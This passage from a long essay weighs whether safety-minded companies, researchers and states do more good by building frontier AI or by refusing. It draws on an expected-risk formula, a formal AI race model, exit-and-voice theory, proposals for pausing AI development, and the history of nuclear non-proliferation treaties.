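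The legitimacy argument is that cautious people make the race look respectable by joining it. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, applies this even to employees who work only on safety. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), he argues that visible safety work helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, which he calls safety-washing. He also complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board gave AI companies credibility by listing their vacancies, including some that had little to do with safety. The charity removed one listing but rejected his main argument, saying that jobs at these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

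Respectability may matter even more for policy. In October 2023, while explaining Anthropic's RSP on a podcast, Amodei said he had some sympathy for an indefinite pause but called it an extreme position that made little sense to him. Supporters of a moratorium complained that policies like the RSP gave politicians a seemingly safe way to let scaling continue, which made their own demand look unreasonable. If every prominent safety researcher had refused to endorse such policies, a halt might have been easier to ask for. But Amodei has since argued for slowing down himself, so building frontier AI does not permanently commit a company to one side of the debate.

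Refusers can also deprive the race of talent and money. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that many firms hire every qualified person they can find rather than fill a fixed number of posts. When someone turns such a firm down, it has one fewer employee. Karpf reports that rival companies offer top AI engineers salaries of eight or nine figures, which suggests that the best are very hard to replace. People on LessWrong who stress this point mention Alec Radford, whose early work at OpenAI led to its GPT models. They argue that progress might have been much slower if a handful of people like him had refused.

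Critics who say that safety-focused companies feed the race extend this argument from individuals to Anthropic's founders. In a 2025 essay, Ellen argued that when the future founders were training language models at OpenAI, no other company was prepared to do it on such a scale. He drew on the journalist Karen Hao's account, in which Google's executives were slow to invest heavily even after GPT-3 and changed course only when ChatGPT appeared. On this view, the founders started the race and then intensified it by setting up a competitor. An early Anthropic employee replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company.

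Money is probably easier to replace than talent. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who also funds AI safety work, accepts that criticism of his investment is fair. But he says prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic if he had not. He admits he hesitated because investing might signal approval.

### Asking everyone to stop

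The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superhuman AI for two decades, wants the whole field to halt. Its president, Nate Soares, has argued that the leading companies should stop trying to make AI more capable, or at least stop publishing their methods. He thinks any one of them could do good by stopping alone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, call on governments to impose a ban. An organisation that asks for a ban has a reason not to build the technology itself, because its opponents would otherwise ask why it should be the exception.

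Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, makes a similar argument. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he answered "Nope" to someone who told him that human-level AI was coming whether he liked it or not. He accepts that each company has a strong incentive to build, but thinks the situation would change if all of humanity knew what many LessWrong users know. He also asks what anyone gains if Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, builds the system that kills them. This is a strong objection if both companies are equally likely to build such a system, but Anthropic's defenders deny that they are.

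One writer gave the hypothetical example of somebody at Anthropic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30 percent if another company does. A critic pointed out that the difference helps only if Anthropic builds it first and the others do not build their own afterwards. If joining the race gives Anthropic a one-in-four chance of being first, the benefit is at most a quarter of 15 percentage points, or just under four. Any danger Anthropic adds by speeding up the race must be subtracted from that benefit, and any improvement it brings about in other companies' behaviour must be added.

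MacAskill objects to MIRI's message that only a ban will do, though he does not mind slowing AI development as one strategy among many. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as putting the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 percent and preferring many measures that each help a little. For someone who thinks this way, refusing to build may mean giving up a useful partial measure for a halt that never happens.

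### What refusers may give up

The most direct challenge to the claim that refusing to build loses an actor no influence is that builders can win rules that outsiders cannot. In the LessWrong arguments, one participant, who was not defending Anthropic's whole record, repeated the company's argument that a frontier company can push for regulation more effectively. Critics responded by pointing to Anthropic's lobbying. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI safety, Anthropic's Jack Clark warned that it might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations and endanger smaller companies. The bill's author replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs. If Clark's warning was misleading, Anthropic used its standing badly, but that is not evidence that it lacked influence. The lobbying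 supports the case for refusal only if being a builder made Anthropic resist strict rules.

Another objection is that if cautious people refuse to build frontier AI, incautious people will build it instead. A commenter on Ellen's 2025 essay argued that this is the main effect of telling people who worry about AI not to build it, and that any delay is a smaller effect. Ellen had already said that he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join the companies, presumably because the public would then trust the companies less. That could work if public distrust led to strict regulation. Otherwise, less cautious people would be building the most dangerous systems.

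Worried employees may also influence their colleagues. In the discussion of Ellen's 2024 post, one reader argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so people who keep saying the technology could kill everyone change what the whole company thinks. He suggested that executives would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a member of the safety team, because worrying is the safety team's job. Engineers also see more of what the company is building and could expose it. Ellen replied that he knew of no researcher who had yet blown the whistle on an AI company.

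Companies that build frontier AI can also ask for a halt. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, records that Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 letter calling for tools to pace AI development, and that Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it. Such a request can be persuasive because it seems to go against the company's commercial interests. But the company gives up little by making the request while it keeps building, so a refuser's request may still be better evidence of conviction.

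### Refusers with something else to offer

A more cautious version of the case is that an actor can refuse to build and still keep the influence it gets from other assets, such as a large market, a scarce input or, as Glover's remark about Russell suggests, a famous name. This version doesn't depend on refusal itself creating influence. A state that could build fairly quickly but chooses not to may even get some leverage from that latent capability.

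Refusing may also make such assets easier to use. A government without its own frontier developer has no national champion to protect when it writes safety rules. But it may have less technical knowledge to draw on, and companies may decide its market is not worth the trouble of complying.

The right to inspect is especially useful because it reduces how much more builders know than everyone else. Karpf argues that it must have the force of law. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the company's staff would eventually apply for jobs there. Evaluators paid equally well by the company's backers would have a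 different reason to be lenient. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

The argument from other assets promises an individual researcher little unless her skills are rare or many others refuse with her.

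## When joining does more good than refusing

Whether a cautious company does more good by building frontier AI or by refusing depends on how far its norms would spread, how much it would speed up the race, and how much it could achieve from outside. Nobody can measure these well, but combining estimates of them in one calculation shows how much two people's estimates have to differ before they reach opposite answers.

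Suppose a cautious actor is deciding whether to join the frontier, and that:

- r is the risk of an AI catastrophe if the actor stays out and does nothing else about AI;
- i is the share of that risk its safety norms would remove if it joined, stayed cautious and influenced other builders;
- k is the chance that it would stay cautious;
- a is the share of risk it would add by speeding up the race;
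- j is the share it would remove by what it did outside, for instance as an evaluator or a campaigner.

If the actor joins, the expected risk is r(1 − k·i + a). If it refuses, the risk is r(1 − j). Joining therefore lowers the risk, compared with refusing, by

r(k·i − a − j).

Joining does more good whenever the part in brackets is positive.

### A worked example

Suppose the baseline risk is 20 percent, i = 0.2, k = 0.6 and a = 0.08. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If the actor would achieve nothing outside (j = 0), the bracket is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, so joining cuts the risk by 0.8 percentage points, to 19.2 percent.

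Now suppose the actor could remove 5 percent of the risk by working outside, so that j = 0.05. Refusing would lower the risk to 19 percent, while joining would still leave it at 19.2 percent, which is 0.2 percentage points higher.

In this version, the actor still gives up influence by refusing. It could expect its norms to remove 12 percent of the risk if it were at the frontier, but only 5 percent from outside. Joining is still worse, because it adds 8 percent to the risk, while the extra influence is expected to remove only 7 percent.

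The break-even value of k is (a + j)/i. Joining is worthwhile if the actor's chance of staying cautious is above 40 percent when j = 0, or above 65 percent when j = 0.05. If a + j is larger than i, even an actor certain to stay cautious should not join. The record of safety-focused companies offers some evidence on i, a and k, and the careers of people who resigned or who work as evaluators or campaigners offer some on j.

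The baseline risk r affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better. Two people who put the risk at 10 percent and 50 percent can agree about joining if they agree about the other four numbers. In practice they may not, because people who think catastrophe is likely often also think careful development would do little to prevent it, so they use a lower i.

### Which simplifications matter

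The formula assumes that a company that stops being cautious merely stops doing good, but such a company might use its standing to weaken the rules. If that added 5 percent to the risk, the gain from joining with j = 0 would halve to 0.4 points, and the break-even k would rise from 40 to 52 percent.

It also treats i and a as independent, although Amodei says that being ahead both strengthens the race to the top and accelerates the field. An actor can choose how far behind the frontier to stay. If staying a generation behind halved i to 0.1 and cut a by three quarters to 0.02, the actor would do exactly as much good as at the frontier. If a fell any further, the actor would do more good by staying behind.

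A second cautious company probably does less good than the first. Once rivals have adopted a safeguard, another company can't reduce that risk further by promoting it, but it still adds money and talent to the race. Evidence that Anthropic was right to join would therefore be weaker evidence that the next cautious company should join.

Adding the shares is a less serious problem, but it can change a close result. Better norms might also reduce the risk from extra speed, in which case the effects should multiply rather than add. The gain with j = 0 then rises to about one point, and with j = 0.05 the choice becomes almost a tie. A difference of 0.2 points is too small to support a firm conclusion.

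For an individual researcher, all the shares are tiny, and *a* includes only what she adds beyond what her replacement would have added. Williams would object to using such a sum to settle George's choice at all, because the sum gives no special weight to what George himself does.

### What another competitor does to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment of an AI race, examines how safely several teams would behave if each wanted to build powerful AI first. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability mostly decides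 the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

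In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(e·n),

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as n rises because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

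Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these risks before and after a third team joins two others.

| What each team knows | Ability matters little (μ = 1) | Ability matters a lot (μ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| Only its own | 56% → 63% | 2.1% → 0.9% |
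| Everyone's | 42% → 53% | 8% → 12% |

An extra team usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and an extra team tends to narrow the gap.

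In 2013 the researchers thought AI development resembled the version in which nobody knows anything, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. Today developers publish test scores and release models that rivals can try, although they keep some models private for months. This is closer to the version with public knowledge, in which another competitor always adds to the danger if it behaves like the others.

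Supporters of Anthropic would deny that it behaves like its competitors. The model can't represent a newcomer that cares less about winning, because all its teams have the same enmity and follow the same strategy. The model also leaves out regulators and customers who prefer safe products, two of the gaps that readers raised in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*.

Most importantly, the model leaves out the copying of safety practices, which i stands for. A team in the model takes more care only when the race gives it a reason to, never because a rival has shown that a precaution is practical. Changing μ can represent part of this effect. If a newcomer publishes methods that halve the speed every team loses by being careful, that is mathematically the same as doubling μ. In the version where teams know only their own capability, with μ = 1 at the start, the third team's entry would raise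 the risk from 56 to 63 percent, but its methods would then lower it to 25 percent. Reducing the speed loss by about 16 percent would be enough to cancel the harm of its entry. The race model therefore gives a good reason to expect a to be positive, but it can't show that a is larger than k·i.

### Exit and voice

People who already work on frontier AI have to decide whether to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation one objects to "exit" and staying to change it "voice". He argued that managers listen more to people who might leave, but that an organisation loses its best critics if those who care most leave first.

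In Gehlbach's game-theoretic paper *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders can prevent damaging departures by changing their policies, and members with a voice get a share of what the organisation gains when people stay. An engineer whose departure would barely hurt her company therefore has little bargaining power, however good her arguments are.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) also compares the two strategies directly, using an economic model in which firms can either pollute, causing harm h, or pay d to become clean. Some investors are altruistic, meaning they give other people's welfare a weight between 0 and 1 in their decisions. These investors can use their voice by voting on what the firm does, or exit by selling their shares.

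The researchers illustrate the difference with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 it could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic chemical. It released the chemical into the Ohio River instead, causing an estimated $350 million of harm. An investor with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have borne about 19 cents of the cost of incineration. If shareholders had been able to decide, she would have supported it as long as she was willing to give up 19 cents for a net benefit to others of $331 million. Selling her shares would have achieved much less, because investors who did not care about the river would have bought most of what altruistic investors sold. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, an investor in the model would sell only if she gave other people's welfare at least 4 percent as much weight as her own.

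Voice therefore produces the best outcome for society if most shareholders are even slightly altruistic. It works because the vote binds everyone, so shareholders who opposed the clean-up also pay their share. If most shareholders are purely selfish, voice won't bring about a worthwhile clean-up. Exit does at least as well in that case, though it never reaches the best outcome. Exit can also do harm by pushing firms into a clean-up that costs more than the damage from the pollution.

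These results don't show that a worried employee should stay. She has no binding vote, and executives can listen to her and then ignore her advice. She also has more to lose than the small investor. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of DuPont, so incineration would have cost the family $3.8 million, and voting for it would have taken far more altruism than a small investor needed. An engineer with a high salary and unvested equity is closer to the Bronfmans' position. She also has to do the work to stay, whereas a shareholder who keeps her shares so that she can vote adds nothing to the pollution, which is why *a* in the formula is roughly zero for the shareholder but not for the engineer.

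Exit may also work better for employees than for investors. Broccardo and colleagues expect worker boycotts to be more effective than consumer boycotts when skilled workers are hard to replace. If one firm dominates hiring and enough workers refuse to join it, they can force it to become clean without losing anything themselves. AI companies compete for staff, so no single employer dominates hiring, but top researchers are scarce.

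The researchers say their biggest omission is treating people's values as fixed. They think exit is better than voice at changing opinion, because a campaign makes news every time a famous person joins it, while a shareholder vote makes news twice at most. They cite evidence that boycotts succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation in the media, not by reducing its sales. But they warn that a determined minority can succeed this way whether or not its goal is good.

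A state has no vote inside a foreign company, but unlike a minority shareholder, it can compel companies that operate on its territory. When states negotiate with each other, however, a majority usually cannot bind a country that rejects the agreement. And if a state has never built frontier AI, its refusal to build it takes nothing away from the companies that do.

### Stopping if the others stop

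A binding rule for all developers would work much like the shareholders' vote, since each developer would make the sacrifice only if the others did too. Until such a rule exists, a developer can promise to stop if its rivals stop. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a similar early pledge from OpenAI's charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. This fits the view of Armstrong and colleagues that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

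*When AI Builds Itself*, an essay of 4 June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, sets out Anthropic's own conditions for a meaningful pause (summarised in AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Calls for Coordinated Industry Pause on Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to halt on shared terms, and each would have to be able to check that "the others have actually stopped" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

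Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the usual name for the collective action problem that a conditional pledge is meant to solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer a joint halt to a continued race. Under a conditional pledge, if rivals can see that a company is still building, they build too. The company therefore can't race while its rivals have stopped, and must choose between a joint halt and a continued race.

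A company's pledge to stop building frontier AI if its rivals stop works only if the rivals can check that it has stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that the company values a continued race at 0, a joint halt at 1 and a secret lead over rivals who have stopped at 4. If the rivals catch it cheating in time, they start again and the race continues. With a probability p of being caught, cheating is worth 4(1 − p) on average, which is more than the joint halt is worth if p is below 75 percent. A more valuable lead would require inspections that are more likely to catch cheating.

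The response to a 2023 open letter fits this reasoning. The letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, called on all developers to pause training for six months. None did, because, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, no company could be confident the others would follow. The companies also had commercial reasons to ignore the letter, so they might not have paused even if they could have verified that others had.

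The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) doubts that verification would ever be enough. It argues that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, governments that kept the agreement could not enforce it on a powerful state that broke it, and that a working pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Governments can threaten to start building again if another state cheats, but the threat fails if the cheater already has a decisive lead, so inspectors have to find violations early.

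Advocates disagree about how much new technology that would take. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for technical tools that would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could start now by putting human inspectors inside the laboratories. Rivals have accepted this kind of intrusion before. In 1987, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, which can look like ordinary computing from outside.

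Inspection could also make the race more dangerous if the pause failed. In the race model, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities, and inspectors might reveal how close the competitors are. Armstrong and colleagues recognised, though, that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Inspectors could avoid much of the problem by reporting only whether a company had stopped training, and not how good its models were.

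A builder that makes a conditional pledge keeps whatever influence it has at the frontier, but it also keeps adding to the risk while it waits. Let q be the increase in the chance of a joint halt due to the pledge, and b the share of risk such a halt would remove. Joining is then better than refusing if k·i + q·b − a − j is positive. In the example with j = 0.05, the total was −0.01. If the pledge made a halt 5 percentage points more likely, and a halt would remove half the risk, the total would rise to 0.015 and joining would be better again. But if the rivals never intend to stop, or the builder sets conditions it knows they will reject, q is zero and the pledge only gives the builder a reason to keep building. A builder can raise q by admitting inspectors before its rivals do and by saying exactly what would count as stopping.

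Researchers could make the same kind of promise without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, proposes that each of them agree to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company also sign. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Ideally, the pledge would also cover Chinese developers, whose staff might risk more than their jobs. Many researchers in the United States depend on work visas and would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if fired.

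Verification is difficult here too. The organisers would have to confirm that each signatory worked at a frontier company without revealing signatories to their employers, and the proposal's author knows of no risk-free way to check a work email address. One commenter said that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need staff at xAI, Elon Musk's company, to cooperate. The author hopes that even a pledge that never took effect would impress governments more than an open letter, because the signatories would have agreed to a personal sacrifice. But they will have given up very little until enough people sign.

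## What states without nuclear weapons won, and failed to win

Nearly every government has promised never to build nuclear weapons, and for more than fifty years many of them have tried to get something in return from the few countries that have the weapons. No other dangerous technology has such a long record of dealings between those who built it and those who didn't. Most of these governments could never have made a bomb, so their experience is weak evidence about the effects of choosing not to build. Canada and Sweden, which could have made one, and South Africa, which made six and gave them up, are closer to a company that could train frontier AI models but won't.

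### The bargain of 1968

Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of getting them, supplied the basic idea for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). From 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, urged the UN General Assembly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement in which countries with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand them over, and countries without them would promise not to make or acquire them. When the Assembly considered the draft NPT in 1968, the resolution before it still cited the Irish one.

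Ireland got its text adopted, but it did not limit existing arsenals. American and Soviet stockpiles kept growing, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Washington and Moscow had their own reasons to want fewer nuclear powers, so they might well have written such a treaty without Ireland.

The final *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. A country that builds a bomb later can't gain that status.

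Under Article II, all other states that sign agree not to make nuclear weapons, acquire them or seek help in making them. Under Article III, these non-nuclear-weapon states must open all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. They promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else, a small concession, since they did not want more nuclear rivals.

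In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. This duty to negotiate is much weaker than the duty not to build a bomb, because a country that has kept its bombs for sixty years can still say it is willing to negotiate. A country without nuclear weapons breaks the treaty as soon as it secretly makes one, and an inspector may catch it.

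Article VI, though weak, was a gain for the states without nuclear weapons. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967 contained no such article, and Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for one. The drafts also made the treaty permanent from the start. After several non-nuclear American allies objected, the negotiators agreed in Article X that a conference would meet after 25 years and decide, by majority vote, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The non-nuclear states, which were the majority, could therefore refuse an indefinite extension in 1995.

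### South Africa in 1995

South Africa went into that conference having already given up nuclear weapons of its own. According to Onderco and Van Wyk (2019), in *Birth of a norm champion*, its apartheid government secretly built six nuclear devices, and on 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them. They closed the plant that made highly enriched uranium, destroyed the weapons blueprints and drew up a full inventory for the IAEA, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. Onderco and Van Wyk attribute the decision more to security and politics than to conscience. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and officials felt pressure to join the treaty before the African National Congress came to power. Nelson Mandela's new government, which had never owned the weapons, then received much of the credit.

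Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time, which would keep up the pressure on the five to disarm. South African diplomats had a similar plan. One of them, du Preez (2026), recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* a memorandum from February 1995 that proposed 15-year renewals, each requiring a positive vote. It advised secrecy so that South Africa could "gain maximum political mileage" as a mediator. On 1 April, about two weeks before the conference, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled the diplomats because he thought the treaty too important to risk. South Africa would instead support making it permanent and separately propose a set of disarmament principles, which du Preez and his colleague Peter Goosen had one night to draft.

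The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, liked the proposal and asked for a full draft. About 25 delegations then negotiated from that draft. The final principles called for a ban on nuclear tests, a treaty to end production of material for bombs, and cuts in arsenals. A companion decision strengthened the treaty's five-yearly reviews. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, 174 of the 179 parties took part in the decision to make the treaty permanent on 11 May 1995. They adopted it without a vote, as part of a "politically binding package" with the other two texts.

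How much South Africa changed depends on how a vote would have gone. Onderco and Van Wyk report that two weeks beforehand, German diplomats counted 101 states firmly committed to permanence and 12 leaning towards it; 90 would have been enough. Canada later submitted a resolution for permanence on behalf of 103 states, and 8 more joined it, according to the United Nations conference record (1995). Du Preez doubts this support would have held. Many delegates admitted privately that they had signed Canada's list without instructions from home, and two campaign groups that studied the speeches estimated that only 63 to 73 delegations favoured unconditional permanence.

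Du Preez is describing his own delegation's greatest success, which gives him a reason to remember the vote as close. Dhanapala's soundings fit parts of both accounts. According to the Acronym Institute, he found a majority for permanence, but most of that majority also wanted a lot more on disarmament, and delegations wanted to avoid a divisive vote. South Africa influenced the promises attached to the treaty, which would probably have become permanent anyway with weaker promises or none.

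Some of that influence may have been American. A few weeks before the decision, President Clinton told Mbeki that permanent renewal was his "top foreign policy priority", according to someone in the room. Du Preez says he has found no evidence that pressure from Washington changed Mbeki's mind. Onderco and Van Wyk think Mbeki probably understood how much the Americans cared and sympathised with them, but they could find no South African record of his reaction. If the pressure worked, the United States, a builder, got what it wanted partly because South Africa, a respected refuser, asked for it.

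If South Africa had instead kept its six devices, it could not have joined the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, because it had exploded nothing before 1967. It would have stayed outside the treaty with India, Israel and Pakistan, with no vote on the treaty's future. R(build) was therefore very low, because the NPT shuts out countries that build late. AI has no such rule, and a company that reached the frontier next year could expect more invitations from governments.

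South Africa also had assets that most refusers lack, including Mandela's reputation and ties to both camps. It had joined the Non-Aligned Movement only in 1994 and could not persuade the bloc to adopt its view, but it helped stop the bloc from uniting behind 25-year renewals.

In return for the principles, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best threat by agreeing to make the treaty permanent. Du Preez concedes that permanence eroded their leverage under Article X, although he suspects that a treaty extended for fixed terms might not have been renewed in 2022. The promises did not stop China from testing a bomb four days after the decision, or France from resuming tests that September. Both stopped in 1996, when the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature. That is the clearest change in conduct to follow from the 1995 package, though the five nuclear-weapon states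 were already negotiating the test ban before the conference met. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, and talks on bomb material have produced no treaty.

### Stronger promises, larger stockpiles

In 1998 Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and a few others formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for disarmament. At the 2000 review conference it negotiated in private with the five nuclear-weapon states and secured 13 "practical steps". These included an "unequivocal undertaking" by those five states to eliminate their arsenals, which goes well beyond Article VI's promise to negotiate. Du Preez, who took part, thinks people who credit the coalition alone forget how much others contributed. The American delegation was willing to bargain, a Norwegian diplomat guided the talks, and the Non-Aligned states had supplied most of the 114 votes for a coalition resolution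 at the UN a few months earlier.

The text was probably the best that states without nuclear weapons have ever got from the five nuclear-weapon states, but it had little effect on their actions. One of the steps was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences, but the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Du Preez writes that the undertakings of 1995 and 2000 "have been relegated to history books".

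The number of nuclear warheads fell from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026. The 2026 figure is an estimate from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. States without nuclear weapons can't claim much credit for this fall, because much of it came before 1995 and most of it resulted from the end of the Cold War and from decisions and agreements in Washington and Moscow.

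The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. About 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft, roughly 100 more than a year before, although revised estimates of Russian forces account for part of that increase. All nine nuclear-armed countries strengthened their arsenals in 2025. In 2021, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many it has. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

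The NPT review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue.

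Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. Russia had little to lose, because nuclear-armed states keep their weapons when there is no agreement. Under a consensus rule, a country without nuclear weapons, such as Iran, can block a text as easily as the United States can, but blocking is of little use for getting the armed states to disarm.

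### A ban without the armed states

Some states without nuclear weapons had already tried writing the rules by themselves. In *treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, traces the ban treaty to the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of these states that focused on what a nuclear war would do to people. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the text, and no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. Its members may not make, test, possess or use nuclear weapons, threaten to use them, or let another country station them on their territory. These rules are much stricter than anything the NPT conferences have produced.

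By autumn 2025 the treaty had 74 full members and 25 more signatories, according to *Majority of the world now signed on to TPNW* by Beyond Nuclear, an American campaign group. Counting the signatories, which have not yet ratified, this is just over half of the world's states. Growth has been slow by the standards of such treaties. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* finds that the treaty fell behind the NPT, the nuclear test ban, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons about three and a half years after opening for signature. The members planned their first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa presiding, according to Arms Control Association's *nuclear ban treaty crosses majority threshold* (2025).

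None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined the treaty, and nothing suggests that any of them has dismantled a warhead because of it. The drafters left members to designate a "competent international authority" later to verify disarmament if one of these countries did join, according to Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. Supporters hope that stigma will eventually affect governments that never sign. Nine years is too short to rule that out, but so far stockpiles are growing.

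At NPT conferences, states without nuclear weapons have had to accept vague wording to get the nuclear-armed states to agree. In 2017 they got the wording they wanted in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons. If the United States and China refused to join a ban on superintelligence, campaigners for the ban could face the same choice between a vague agreement that both countries would accept and a strict one without them.

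### Bevan and the British bomb

The most famous argument that a country needs nuclear weapons to have a say came from Aneurin Bevan, the British Labour Party's spokesman on foreign affairs. He was the hero of the party's left wing, which expected him to oppose that argument. At the party conference in October 1957, he spoke against a motion for Britain to give up nuclear weapons unilaterally, warning that passing it would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". Bevan wanted Britain to help restrain both superpowers, and he believed that neither would listen to a country that had just given up its weapons and upset its alliances.

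Britain kept the bomb. Congress had cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946, but in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapons designs with the British again. By then British scientists had shown that they could build hydrogen bombs without American help, so they had something to trade. This is good evidence that builders gain access to other builders' knowledge.

Britain was also one of the three countries that negotiated the partial test ban of 1963. Its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pressed President Kennedy to try again when talks stalled, although the Americans and Soviets settled most of the final text between themselves. Five years later, the NPT named Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States as its depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records, and it could not enter into force until all three had ratified it. France and China were also eligible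 for this role because they had nuclear weapons, but they missed out on it by staying away from the negotiations, and they joined the treaty only in 1992.

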